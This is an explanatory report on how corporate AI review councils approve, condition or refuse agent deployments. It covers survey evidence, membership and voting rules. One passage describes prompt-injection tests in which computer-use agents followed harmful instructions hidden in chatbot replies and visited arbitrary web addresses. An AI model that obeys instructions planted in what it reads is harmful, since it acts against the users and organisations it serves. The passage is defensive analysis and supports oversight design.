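# How corporate AI review councils decide on agent deployments

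## What is an AI review council, and what does it decide about an agent?

An AI review council is a standing committee inside a company that reviews proposed uses of artificial intelligence and either decides whether they may go ahead or advises the people who decide. Its members come from several departments, usually legal, security, privacy, risk and technology, and from the business units that want the systems. Companies use many names for these committees, including AI governance council, AI ethics committee and data ethics committee. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI and heard about eight such committees. The researchers grouped them under the label "algorithm review board", which none of the eight used.

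More and more of the proposals concern agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, meaning software connections that let it send messages, change records or spend money. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Still, agents generally have some freedom to plan, decide and act towards a goal that a user sets. In most of the agents now under discussion, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, picks the next step and calls the tools.

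Suppose a sales department wants an agent that reads staff calendars and email and arranges meetings with customers. The department describes the agent to the council, and someone must decide whether it may run, what it may read and what it may do without asking.

### Bodies that resemble a review council

A committee of the board of directors sits above management and rarely handles a case of this size. Its members would see the sales department's agent, if at all, as a line in a summary. Most large US companies have added AI to the duties of an existing board committee, usually audit, according to EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season*. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* describes the board's job as overseeing strategic decisions and holding management accountable for the results. For example, Citigroup tells its shareholders that the board's Technology Committee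 reviews information from management about the bank's policies, practices and standards on generative AI, according to Wenger (2026) in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*.

People confuse internal committees that review AI deployments with board committees that oversee AI, which can distort estimates of how common review committees are. TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?* is about internal review committees, but as evidence that they are spreading, it cites a figure on S&P 500 companies whose designated committees oversee AI. It also treats that figure as a sign of board-level attention. Growth in board oversight is not evidence that more companies review individual agents.

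An outside ethics advisory board consists of experts who are not managers at the company. OpenAI announced one in October 2025. Its members advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). They later warned against a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT (The Decoder, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*). OpenAI, which kept the final decision, postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said that the feature was still coming.

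Some companies instead give the decision to one accountable person, often called the chief AI officer or chief data officer. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed had such an officer, and three of those four also had a review board. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility of a single decision-maker, but they worried about one person's narrow knowledge, workload, conflicts of interest and personality, and about what happens when that person leaves. *Management Structures and Functions* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews from 2017 to 2019, found that when a company has both an officer and a committee, they may share the judgement calls, and the committee usually takes the ones with the highest stakes. A company can also do without a council. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, told TechTarget that it spreads the work across leadership,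 IT, legal and staff development.

### What a review can end in

Some councils have go/no-go power, meaning they decide whether a system may go into service, while others can only advise. A model charter in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the company's governance function the power to "approve, condition or refuse any deployment" and to halt any system already running. An advisory body can consider the same questions, but a manager elsewhere may reject its advice or never read it.

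For the sales department's agent, a review could end in any of five ways:

- Approval lets the department switch the agent on as proposed.
- Conditional approval lets it go ahead only with stated changes, limits or checks. The agent might have to ask a person before it writes to anyone outside the company.
- A return for more work sends the proposal back without a decision, perhaps because nobody has tested the agent on a shared mailbox.
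- Refusal means that the agent may not go into service.
- An entry in a register records that the agent exists, who owns it and what it does, and nobody decides anything.

Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* describes much the same options. In its scheme, a committee with approval powers can approve a project, approve it with conditions, or ask to review it again after changes, while a consultative committee reports on the ethical issues and leaves the decision to the project team.

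Conditions on an approval can limit an agent's risks. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first rolled out AI coding agents only to its own employees, on less critical systems, and with no connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. IMDA presents this as a way to learn about the risks while they are still small, and a council could write the same limits into an approval.

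If a council returns a proposal twice and the department then gives up, the council has in effect refused it, but no refusal is recorded. Anyone who counts only formal refusals will therefore undercount the projects that a council stopped. A register can make a council seem to have made more decisions than it did, because readers can mistake entries for decisions. But it does help a company tell the AI it knows about from shadow AI, the tools that staff use without approval.

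Many companies assign each proposal a risk tier, a category that determines how much review it receives and from whom. The drug company MSD, for example, gives agents with little freedom of action a lighter review than those with more. High-risk or disputed cases go to a more senior person or body, a step known as escalation.

### Why an agent is harder to approve

A council that reviews a model for scoring loan applications can concentrate on how often the score is wrong, and for whom. A person or another program then acts on the score. Similarly, a chatbot's draft has to be used before it has consequences. An agent can act on its own output, so its mistakes can take effect without that separate step.

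Suppose the scheduling agent handles 500 messages a day and misreads one in a hundred. If it is only allowed to draft replies, staff can catch the five bad drafts each day before they go out, but if it is allowed to send them, five wrong messages a day go to customers. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, so the council couldn't use an accuracy test to distinguish the two versions. They differ in the agent's permissions, which are the data it may read and the actions it may take.

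How easily someone can undo an action matters too. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, or how much it chooses its own steps. A council has to consider both, because an agent that follows a fixed procedure with broad access poses different risks from one that improvises with narrow access.

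An agent is more likely to make a mistake when a task has more steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes the whole task without a mistake only about 90 percent of the time. In practice, errors may not be independent, because a wrong figure at the start can make every later step that relies on it wrong too.

Attackers can also plant instructions in text that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would, and had them interact with a chatbot that included harmful instructions in its replies. In some instances the agent followed them and went to arbitrary web addresses. A customer's email could carry such an instruction to the scheduling agent, and good results on ordinary email would not prevent the agent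 from following it. But an agent that has no means of forwarding attachments cannot be tricked into forwarding one. This is why IMDA prefers access controls that block a tool outright to written instructions telling the agent not to use it.

Requiring a person to approve each action works less well than it sounds, because people who face a stream of requests tire of them, or come to trust a system that has usually been right, and start approving requests with little scrutiny. IMDA suggests tracking how often human approvers reject or change what the agent proposes, since a very low rate may mean that nobody is checking carefully.

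Finally, an agent may change after it is approved. Its supplier can replace the underlying model. Someone in sales can rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the agent its role and limits. The department can connect it to the customer database, which arguably makes it a different agent from the one the council saw. Approval therefore needs some provision for re-review on a set date or after a change or an incident. IMDA recommends that companies define these triggers in advance and match the review to the change: a light process for small refinements to a prompt, a full one for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate fresh risk assessment for a change that affects high-stakes decisions. The light process deserves some suspicion, because IMDA warns in the same passage that small modifications can cascade through a complex system, and a one-line change to a prompt is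 a small modification.

None of these problems is wholly new, since ordinary software has permissions and companies retrain older models. But agents combine the access of ordinary software with the unpredictability of a language model, so a review designed for only one of those will miss part of the risk.

### The three lines, and two older kinds of review

Many companies describe risk control as having "three lines". The scheme comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, which revised it in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. The first line is the business unit, which owns the risk and runs the controls. A sales department, for example, answers for what its agent sends to customers. The second line is specialist functions such as risk and compliance, which supply expertise, monitor the business unit and challenge it. The third line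 is internal audit, which gives independent assurance that the whole arrangement works. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that internal audit reports to the board and keeps out of management decisions.

A review council brings together the business unit and the specialist functions. Internal auditors can observe, but an auditor who votes on an approval will later have to audit their own decision. The boundary between the business and the functions that challenge it is also less clear than the Three Lines Model implies. The governance writer Norman Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that information security designs and operates its own controls while also challenging other people's. On a council, the security specialist who questions an agent's access may have built the system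 that grants it. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes, which requires more than membership of the council.

AI review councils can be compared with two older forms of review. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. In the United States, this requirement covers federally regulated or funded research. Model risk management (MRM) is how banks inventory, test, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on.

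### What evidence exists

Outsiders know about review councils from a few interview studies, one detailed case study, reviews by financial supervisors, company disclosures and surveys of uneven quality. Interviews get closest to daily practice, though Hadley and colleagues deliberately chose technical staff, who may not see how the rest of the company handles a case. Company statements are self-interested. For example, one of the executives TechTarget quotes on the need for powerful committees runs a firm that sells AI governance software. Charters and official frameworks show how someone thinks a council should work, but a charter alone can't show whether actual practice differs from the formal structure, a gap that scholars of organisations call decoupling.

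Companies rarely publish minutes or records of refusals, which would settle much of this. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 8 percent of 3,048 US companies disclosed that their boards oversee AI. Interviewees outside government told Hadley and colleagues that AI policies generally stayed inside the organisation, and the researchers withheld the boards' names to protect confidentiality. One interviewee complained that audit paperwork is useless once it is covered by legal privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers secret. There are also good reasons for confidentiality. Northeastern University advises keeping deliberations confidential enough to protect committee members, who may have to object to a project that their employer wants. A successful refusal also leaves little for an outsider to find, since the agent never runs and so can't cause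 the incident it might have caused.

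## How many companies have one?

Nobody knows how many companies have an AI review council. Published estimates range from 39 percent to about 75 percent, but they come from different groups of people answering different questions. By 2026, most large companies that use AI probably have some committee with AI on its agenda, but far fewer would call their arrangements mature.

Four of the surveys counted committees. Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, polled a webinar audience. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) gives the results of a survey by the IAPP, a membership body for privacy and AI governance professionals. The network equipment maker Cisco published its figures in *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026). Sedgwick, which administers insurance claims, surveyed leaders of Fortune 500 companies, according to *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational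 reality lags* (Estrada, 2025). IBM asked about the board of directors instead, according to *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026).

Other reports examine how good a company's governance is or what it covers. They include Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) and Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026). EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) covers approvals at technology companies, among other subjects. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, looked at how people supervise agents that are already running.

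In the table, quotation marks show a publisher's own wording. The other entries paraphrase how the publisher describes its question.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What it counted | Result | What the publisher or sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | June 2024 | 1,808 people at a Gartner webinar | Has an "AI board" | 55% | Research and advice for executives |
| IAPP, in Fuelle and Sentinella | Spring 2024 | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories | "AI governance committee solely for AI or where AI is discussed among other topics" | 39% | Membership and training; co-author's firm, Credo AI, sells AI governance software |
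| Cisco | September 2025 | Over 5,200 IT, technology and security staff with privacy duties, 12 countries | Has a dedicated AI governance committee | About 75% | Networking and security products |
| Sedgwick, in Estrada | Reported December 2025 | 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies | Has an AI risk committee | 70% | Risk and claims services |
| IBM, in Gibson | Reported October 2026 | More than 3,200 senior executives, eight countries in Europe and the Middle East | Board-level responsibility for AI risk; dedicated board-level AI committee | 98%; 26% | AI software and consulting |
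| Deloitte | Published January 2026 | 3,235 IT and business leaders, 24 countries | Has a "mature model" for governing autonomous agents | 21% | Consulting and audit |
| McKinsey | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations | Reaches level three of four on McKinsey's scale for governance, and for agent controls | About a third | Consulting |
| Grant Thornton | February to March 2026 | 950 senior leaders in 10 industries | Lacks strong confidence of passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days | 78% | Accounting and consulting |
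| Schellman | April to May 2026 | 525 US professionals at companies with 500 or more employees | Formal AI governance policy; "fully mature" programme | 57%; 27% | AI audits and certification |
| EY | January to February 2026 | 500 leaders at US technology companies with 5,000 or more employees | Manages AI approvals and guardrails centrally | 70% | Consulting and audit |
| Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Lets agents do low-risk tasks alone, with human review of higher-risk actions | 53% | Sponsor, Token Security, sells security products |

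### Where the 55 percent comes from

The claim that 55 percent of organisations have an AI oversight committee comes from a Gartner webinar poll. The webinar was about assessing the cost, risk and value of AI, so the audience was already interested in the subject, and Gartner warned that the results do not represent the market. An "AI board" also does not necessarily review deployments. When Gartner asked executives for the board's top three focuses, only 26 percent named governance.

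Writers who repeat the figure sometimes leave out these cautions. In a briefing from April 2026, Brandon Sneider dates the poll to 2025, calls the "AI board" a "formal AI oversight committee" and rates the figure as highly credible. His readers would mistake a webinar poll that was almost two years old for a recent count of formal committees.

The IAPP report that gives the 39 percent figure has 2025 in its title, but the IAPP collected the answers in spring 2024. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes another IAPP governance survey, run from April to June 2025, but the public summary gives no new figure for AI committees.

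### Who answers

The choice of respondents can change a survey's result by ten points. In the IAPP survey, 49 percent of respondents whose organisations were working on AI governance had a committee, compared with 5 percent of the others. Since 77 percent of the organisations were working on it, the overall figure is 0.77 × 49 plus 0.23 × 5, or about 39 percent. If the IAPP had surveyed only the first group, it would have reported 49 percent.

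Several of the other publishers also surveyed people involved with AI. Deloitte surveyed only people directly involved in their organisation's AI programme, while McKinsey sought people with responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Schellman's respondents evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. A company where nobody has such a role is unlikely to appear in these samples and also unlikely to have a council.

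Company size matters too. In the IAPP survey, 28 percent of respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. EY excluded organisations that small. Fuelle and Sentinella point out that a committee may be irrelevant for a smaller company, presumably because the few people concerned can just talk to each other. Use of AI makes an even bigger difference. About half of the organisations that used AI for purposes such as data analysis or customer interactions had a committee, compared with 9 percent of those that did not use AI.

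Some of the gap between the IAPP's 39 percent and Cisco's 75 percent may be real growth, because Cisco ran its survey about a year and a half later. But Cisco surveyed IT and security staff who handle privacy, mostly in a different set of countries, so the two figures can't show how much growth there was.

Most respondents were also rating their own employer, and their view depends on their job. In Grant Thornton's survey, 54 percent of chief operating officers were concerned about regulatory and compliance uncertainty around agents, but only 20 percent of chief information and technology officers were. Executives who disagree that much about the risks may well disagree about whether their company has them under control. A survey answered mostly by technology chiefs could therefore produce more favorable results than one answered mostly by operations chiefs.

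### What they answer

IBM's survey gives the clearest example of how the question changes the answer, because both figures come from the same executives. In the survey, 98 percent said they had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 26 percent had a dedicated board-level AI committee. A company that added AI to its audit committee's duties would be in the first group but not the second. Neither figure measures how many companies have a review council.

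Surveys of large US companies show a similar gap. In Sedgwick's survey, 70 percent of respondents said their company had an "AI risk committee", while PwC cites a count by the data firm ESGAUGE that found a technology committee on only 17 percent of S&P 500 boards. Management committees, which the board count leaves out, could explain much of the difference. Some of Sedgwick's respondents may also have counted an older risk committee that now discusses AI.

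Schellman found a written policy at 57 percent of companies, but a policy can exist without anybody to apply it. Fuelle and Sentinella noticed in their case studies that companies often have a written policy but no dedicated staff until they decide AI is central to their strategy.

Surveys find much lower numbers when they ask about maturity. Only 23 percent of organisations in Cisco's survey lacked a dedicated AI governance committee, but just 12 percent described their committees as mature and proactive. Deloitte found that 21 percent had a mature model for governing agents. This has been restated as about 80 percent lacking one, which is easy to misread as 80 percent having no governance. The 80 percent includes any company whose respondent thinks the work is unfinished, even if it has an active council. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what agents may decide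 alone, real-time monitoring and records of everything an agent did. They do not include a committee, although Deloitte recommends bringing several departments together to set policy and handle escalations.

To avoid relying on companies' ratings of themselves, McKinsey scored their answers on its own four-level scale. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Companies that had made a specific function clearly accountable for responsible AI averaged as high as 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. The scores still depend on what respondents told McKinsey. McKinsey also counts clear accountability as part of good governance, which makes its link to higher scores less surprising.

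Two findings about audit readiness may be compatible, even though they look different. Grant Thornton found that 78 percent of leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, while Schellman found that 74 percent believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today. A person who is fairly confident would fall into both groups, and the samples and audits also differ.

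Schellman goes further in its headline, saying that only 27 percent of companies "actually are" ready for an audit. That figure is the share of companies that called their own programmes fully mature. Schellman did not audit them, and a company might pass an audit with a programme it still regards as unfinished. Schellman sells such audits, which is a reason to read the headline with some suspicion. Consulting firms have a similar interest in finding potential clients unprepared.

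Even a perfect count of councils would not show what they decide. A company would answer yes whether its council had met once or had sent back half of its proposals. EY came closest to asking about the power to stop a project. Half of its respondents said that their AI governance or ethics leaders could independently halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical guardrails, and 42 percent said that this would take the board or the chief executive. Those answers concern individual leaders as much as councils, and they don't show whether anyone has used the power.

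### How many agents get approval?

Few surveys cover approval to deploy agents. EY's poll is about the closest, though it covers AI projects in general. In it, 70 percent of technology companies managed AI approvals centrally, yet executives reported that 52 percent of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. These figures can both be true, because a company can have a central process that half of its departments' projects never enter. The 52 percent must be partly guesswork, however, since executives are least likely to know about the projects that bypassed them.

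EY's poll also contains less about agents than its title suggests. EY defines "autonomous AI" as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human capability, and an agent that arranges meetings falls far short of that definition.

The Cloud Security Alliance found that 82 percent of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the security company Token Security commissioned the survey. If the finding is even roughly right, many companies don't have a complete list of their agents, so they can't say what share of them anyone approved. The 53 percent in the table who have people review higher-risk actions are describing supervision after deployment, which a team could do without any council having seen the agent.

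Schellman asked companies that were testing or running agents which controls they had. Its *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026) reports that 54 percent had assigned roles and accountability for agents' decisions, and 52 percent had defined requirements for human oversight and escalation. State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) adds three more controls from the full report: 57 percent had policies specific to agents, 57 percent had technical controls, and 56 percent carried out risk assessments, tests or audits. Schellman does not say how many companies had all five, but based on these figures the share could be anywhere from zero to 52 percent.

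State of AI reports that 32 percent of companies in the same survey required a person to review every action an agent took, 38 percent required review only for high-risk decisions, and 22 percent had set thresholds that trigger a review. Agents were in production at 78 percent of the companies with mature governance but only 22 percent of those with developing governance. State of AI warns that this does not prove governance speeds up deployment, since a company with money and capable engineers is more likely to have both mature governance and agents in production.

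Gravitee, which according to IT Brief UK sells software for managing agents, published a survey with an approval figure of 14.4 percent, but sources differ on what the figure measures. Shadow AI Watch (2026) describes it as the share of agents that went live with full security and IT approval. Infonaligy's *Only 14% of AI Agent Deployments Have Full Security Approval* describes it as the share of technical teams with full approval for their agents.

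The share of agents with approval can differ from the share of companies whose agents are all approved. If nine companies each run one approved agent and a tenth runs 91 unapproved ones, 9 percent of the agents have approval, but 90 percent of the companies have approval for all their agents. Under either reading, the other 85.6 percent includes agents with partial approval. Sign-off from security and IT is also not the same as a decision by a council.

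### Does any law require a council?

No general law appears to require a company to set up an AI review council. The EU AI Act gives companies duties but lets them decide how to organise the work. A provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system that assigns responsibilities, and a company that uses one must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These high-risk duties apply from December 2027, according to Gibson. Among US states, Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 and before later changes, required companies that use high-risk systems to have a risk management policy and programme, but not a committee. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is voluntary, as Schellman notes. Under it, top management must assign responsibilities but need not set up a council. Customers could still require certification,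 and Schellman, which sells it, predicts that contracts will require governance certifications by 2027. Banks also have to consider what their supervisors expect.

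## Who sits on a council, and can it refuse a deployment?

Councils have no standard membership, and some cannot refuse a deployment. The most detailed evidence comes from Hadley and colleagues, who interviewed people about eight boards between July and September 2023. Five of the boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, while the other three could only advise.

### Eight boards compared

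The researchers contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 of them for 30 to 60 minutes each. They set quotas to get a spread of sectors and types of organisation, but did not aim for a representative sample. RTI International, the nonprofit research institute where they work, calls the study one of the first detailed explorations of such boards across sectors.

The table shows what interviewees said. "Asynchronously" means members read and comment on documents in their own time, with few or no meetings.

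| Board | Sector | Members | Volunteers or part of the job | What it reviews | When it meets | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government | Privacy officers, researchers, people from industry and nonprofits | Volunteers | Depends on risk | Quarterly | No decision power |
| 2 | Technology | At least one technical person and one who studies technology's social effects | Volunteers | Documentation | As needed before a release | No decision power |
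| 3 | Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Volunteers | Everything | As needed before a release | Majority vote |
| 4 | Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Volunteers | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote |
| 5 | Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Part of the job | Everything | Monthly, plus asynchronously and as needed before a release | Co-chairs decide |
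| 6 | Health | Clinicians | Volunteers | What developers ask it to review | Asynchronously | No decision power |
| 7 | Finance | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Asynchronously | Consensus |
| 8 | Finance | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Asynchronously | Consensus |

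Six of the eight boards were in health or finance, so the table provides little evidence about other sectors. All four health interviewees and both finance interviewees had a board, but only one of the five in technology did. Seven of the nine interviewees without a board called the idea promising, and one disagreed because their organisation was small.

Boards with more power also seem to have done more work. All four boards that reviewed everything could refuse a deployment, and so could all three whose members served as part of their job. The three boards without decision power all relied on volunteers. With only eight boards, this could be chance, but it would make sense for a company to staff a board properly if the board can hold up a release. One interviewee said that volunteers were slow to contribute because their main jobs came first, but two others said that more people volunteered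 than their board needed.

The study also predates the spread of agents, and only three of the 17 interviewees discussed using generative AI, so it can't show how these boards would handle an agent. Only one board, number 4, was described as including security staff. A council without a security specialist would struggle to judge what an agent can reach through its tools. However, some interviewees gave only a minimum membership, so security staff may have attended other boards too.

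### Who gets a seat

Board 4 was closest to the usual idea of a council, with lawyers, security staff and operations staff as members. Boards 7 and 8 consisted mainly of model risk officers, and board 6 mainly of clinicians.

The companies that Hirsch and colleagues interviewed had broader committees, which generally included legal, privacy, security, communications, data analytics and engineering, as well as the business unit whose project was under review. Some added government affairs or corporate social responsibility. But the researchers chose companies that had made a significant commitment to data ethics, and they finished their interviews in 2019.

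More recent figures show which departments work on AI governance, but not who sits on a council. In its spring 2024 survey, the IAPP (2025) asked which functions had or would have additional responsibility for AI governance. Privacy came first (57 percent), followed by legal (55 percent), security (53 percent) and IT (52 percent). Ethics had 35 percent, and product development and internal audit had 25 percent each. Privacy and legal teams were also the most likely to have primary responsibility, at 22 percent each. The IAPP's close ties to the privacy profession may have raised the figures for privacy.

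Hirsch and colleagues suggest that privacy teams got this role mostly by default. Staff already took questions about personal data to these teams, so they took their AI questions there too. That history could skew what a council notices. A privacy officer would see at once that the sales department's scheduling agent reads staff calendars, but might pay less attention to what happens when it books the wrong customer.

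A newer study, *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025), covers 36 federally funded medical research centres in the US. Their leaders, many of whom also answered for an affiliated hospital, described how their institutions decide on generative AI. Committees drawn from several departments led the decisions at 81 percent of institutions. Senior leaders took part at 94 percent, and nurses, patients and community representatives took part much less often. Only 36 percent involved an ethicist. The eight institutions that reported no formal committee, or weren't sure they had one, involved no patients or community representatives. Having a committee may therefore open decisions to more people, but eight institutions are too few to be confident.

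Published advice for hospitals recommends a wider group than that. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* collects recommendations that appear in at least two published frameworks. The committee it describes would include data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethics and legal experts, and patients or whoever else the tool is for. A radiologist quoted in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that many British NHS trusts, which run public hospitals, still had no AI committee and didn't know "who should be on it".

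Northeastern University recommends that a council include technical, ethical, legal and subject-matter experts, and in some cases a member of the public. It notes that committees overseeing animal and stem-cell research often have at least one member from outside the organisation, who is free of its internal pressures. Of the eight boards in Hadley's study, only the government one clearly included outsiders. An outsider on a company's council would have to see confidential plans, which may be why companies are reluctant to appoint one.

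Companies have more specialists to choose from than they used to. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that work once left to individual enthusiasts increasingly belongs to dedicated staff, such as AI ethics specialists and policy analysts. However, some of the studies found that organisations in finance, healthcare and human resources formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. A council can have the same problem if a department with a seat sends someone who can't assess an agent.

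Few of these studies could show which mix of members works best. Of the 161, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

Most existing ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members, according to Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, a guide for AI developers. Larger boards can take on more cases, while smaller ones reach agreement more easily but suffer more from a single member's conflict of interest. Two of Hadley's interviewees had boards of 12 or more that handed reviews to subcommittees of three or four. On a board like that, most members may be relying on a few colleagues' reading of the proposal.

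### What one objector can do

Suppose six of a council's seven members want to approve the scheduling agent. The seventh, the security specialist, objects because the agent can write to people outside the company without anyone's approval. The council's decision rule determines whether the company can deploy the agent.

If approval has to be unanimous, as on board 4, any member can veto the agent, so the security specialist's objection blocks it. If a majority is enough, as on board 3, the agent passes by six votes to one, and the specialist would have to win over three colleagues to stop it.

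If the chair decides, only the chair has a veto, and the chair can also approve the agent even if all six other members object. Board 5 had co-chairs, and the study does not specify whether both had to agree. If they did, only the co-chairs had a veto, and each could use it alone.

Boards 7 and 8 decide by consensus, a less precise rule. It usually means that members keep talking until nobody objects strongly enough to block the proposal. In principle, the security specialist can veto a deployment, but only by continuing to object while six colleagues wait. The outcome also depends heavily on who declares that the group agrees. Working asynchronously could help objectors by letting them write their objections instead of raising them in a meeting. But if the chair treats silence as agreement, an agent could be approved because some members never opened the file.

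A council's decision rule can matter more than its members' opinions. Suppose each of seven members would independently approve 90 percent of proposals. If the chair decided alone, 90 percent would pass. Under majority rule, 99.7 percent would pass, because four members would have to object to the same proposal to stop it. If approval had to be unanimous, only about 48 percent would pass (0.9 to the seventh power). Real members hear the same presentation and persuade each other, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but one council might still refuse far more proposals than another whose members are equally strict.

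A veto can also be useful when nobody uses it. Under unanimity, the security specialist can offer to vote yes if the agent only drafts messages and a person sends them. The other six have a reason to accept, since the alternative is no agent. Under majority rule, they can ignore the offer. But unanimity also lets a member with a poor reason bargain this way.

Details of voting procedure can decide a close case. Schuett notes that a board can count a majority from all its members or only from those present. Suppose three members support the agent and four oppose it, so it fails if everyone attends. If three opponents are away and the rule counts only those present, it passes by three votes to one, provided that four members meet the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote). Schuett thinks members with a conflict of interest have to abstain, which on this council would probably include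 whoever represents the sales department.

Schuett also warns that a board that needs too many votes or too high a quorum may be biased towards inaction. A deadlock keeps an agent switched off if it needs the council's approval to run, but lets it run if the council has to act to stop it. In the second case, a unanimity rule would let any one member block the other six from stopping the agent.

A company can give a veto to only some council members, who, as Northeastern University mentions, could have "an overriding negative vote". For example, the security specialist might have a veto over an agent's permissions but an ordinary vote on everything else. The other members might then stop thinking about permissions because someone else is in charge of them.

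Northeastern University also suggests that committees could allow dissenting reports and keep individual votes anonymous, with one member announcing every decision. On an advisory board, where there is no vote to win, a written dissent may be the most an objector can achieve. The person who makes the final decision would at least know that somebody disagreed.

### How binding is a refusal?

A council that can refuse a deployment has that power only because management granted it. Schuett considers it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Senior management can disband the board, and members who recommend unpopular measures have little protection. An external board can sign a contract with the company, but the company could still break it and accept the legal liability. External boards also get information more slowly and know less about how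 the company works, which would be a serious handicap for routine decisions about agents.

Writers disagree about how much power a review board needs. A commentary in Fortune (2022) argued that companies must let AI review boards enforce their decisions and that every chief executive must work out how. Northeastern University says the power to block a project may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects and may be too burdensome for others. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls for bodies that can veto military uses of AI research, with triggers set in advance, appeals and protection from retaliation.

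*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that AI developers set up a board, possibly an external one, that must approve a new system before the company uses it internally. The board would then write the policy on who may use the system and for what. This resembles conditional approval, because the board that approves the system also sets the limits on its use. According to the paper, even an external board can fail if others have the authority to overrule or disband it.

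These are arguments about design, and Hadley's interviews offer only modest support for them. Six interviewees named enforcing responsibility as a challenge, and the researchers add that it was a particular problem where the board had no go/no-go power. But when asked what makes governance succeed, ten named integration with the organisation's existing bodies or methods and six named support from leadership. The researchers paraphrase one interviewee as saying, "If your boss cares, you care." An advisory council that the chief executive listens to might therefore stop more deployments than a council with formal power but no support from leadership. Schuett similarly argues that senior members matter most on boards that can only advise, because executives are more likely to listen to them.

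The interviews established which boards had the power to refuse, but not how often they used it.

### One officer or a committee?

Hadley's interviewees preferred a board to a single officer because a group with varied expertise avoids many of the weaknesses they saw in one decision-maker. Only four of the 17 worked with such an officer, so their preference deserves some caution. Officers may be more common than the interviews suggest. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which 56 percent of more than 850 organisations relied solely on a chief data officer or someone similar for responsible AI compliance.

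A committee doesn't solve every problem that interviewees saw in relying on a single officer. It spreads the workload only if members have time for it, and a member from the business unit has a conflict of interest. A committee is also slower than a single officer, and it is less clear who is responsible for its decisions.

Of the three organisations with both an officer and a board, one was the government body. Its board had no decision power, so the officer presumably decided after hearing its advice. The other two were the finance companies, whose boards decided by consensus. The study does not explain who would have the final say there if the officer and the board disagreed. The two models can also differ little in practice, because a council whose chair decides alone is close to an officer with six advisers. At AI developers, one person often makes the decision anyway. *Evaluating AI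 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that chief executives mostly kept substantial discretion over go/no-go decisions.

Many organisations have not settled who answers for AI. In a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, 28 percent of respondents said the board or executives would bear ultimate responsibility, 18 percent said the chief information or technology officer, and 13 percent said the chief information security officer. Another 20 percent didn't know. A council could make this worse, since members who approve an agent together can each blame the others. One remedy is to name an owner for every agent, so that someone is responsible for it even when a group approved it.

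### Approval times and measures of success

A finance interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant, while complex ones took between two weeks and a month. A health interviewee said approval could take over a year for tools used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. These are two people's estimates, and neither concerned agents. If an agent's review took a year, the supplier might replace the underlying model before the council had finished.

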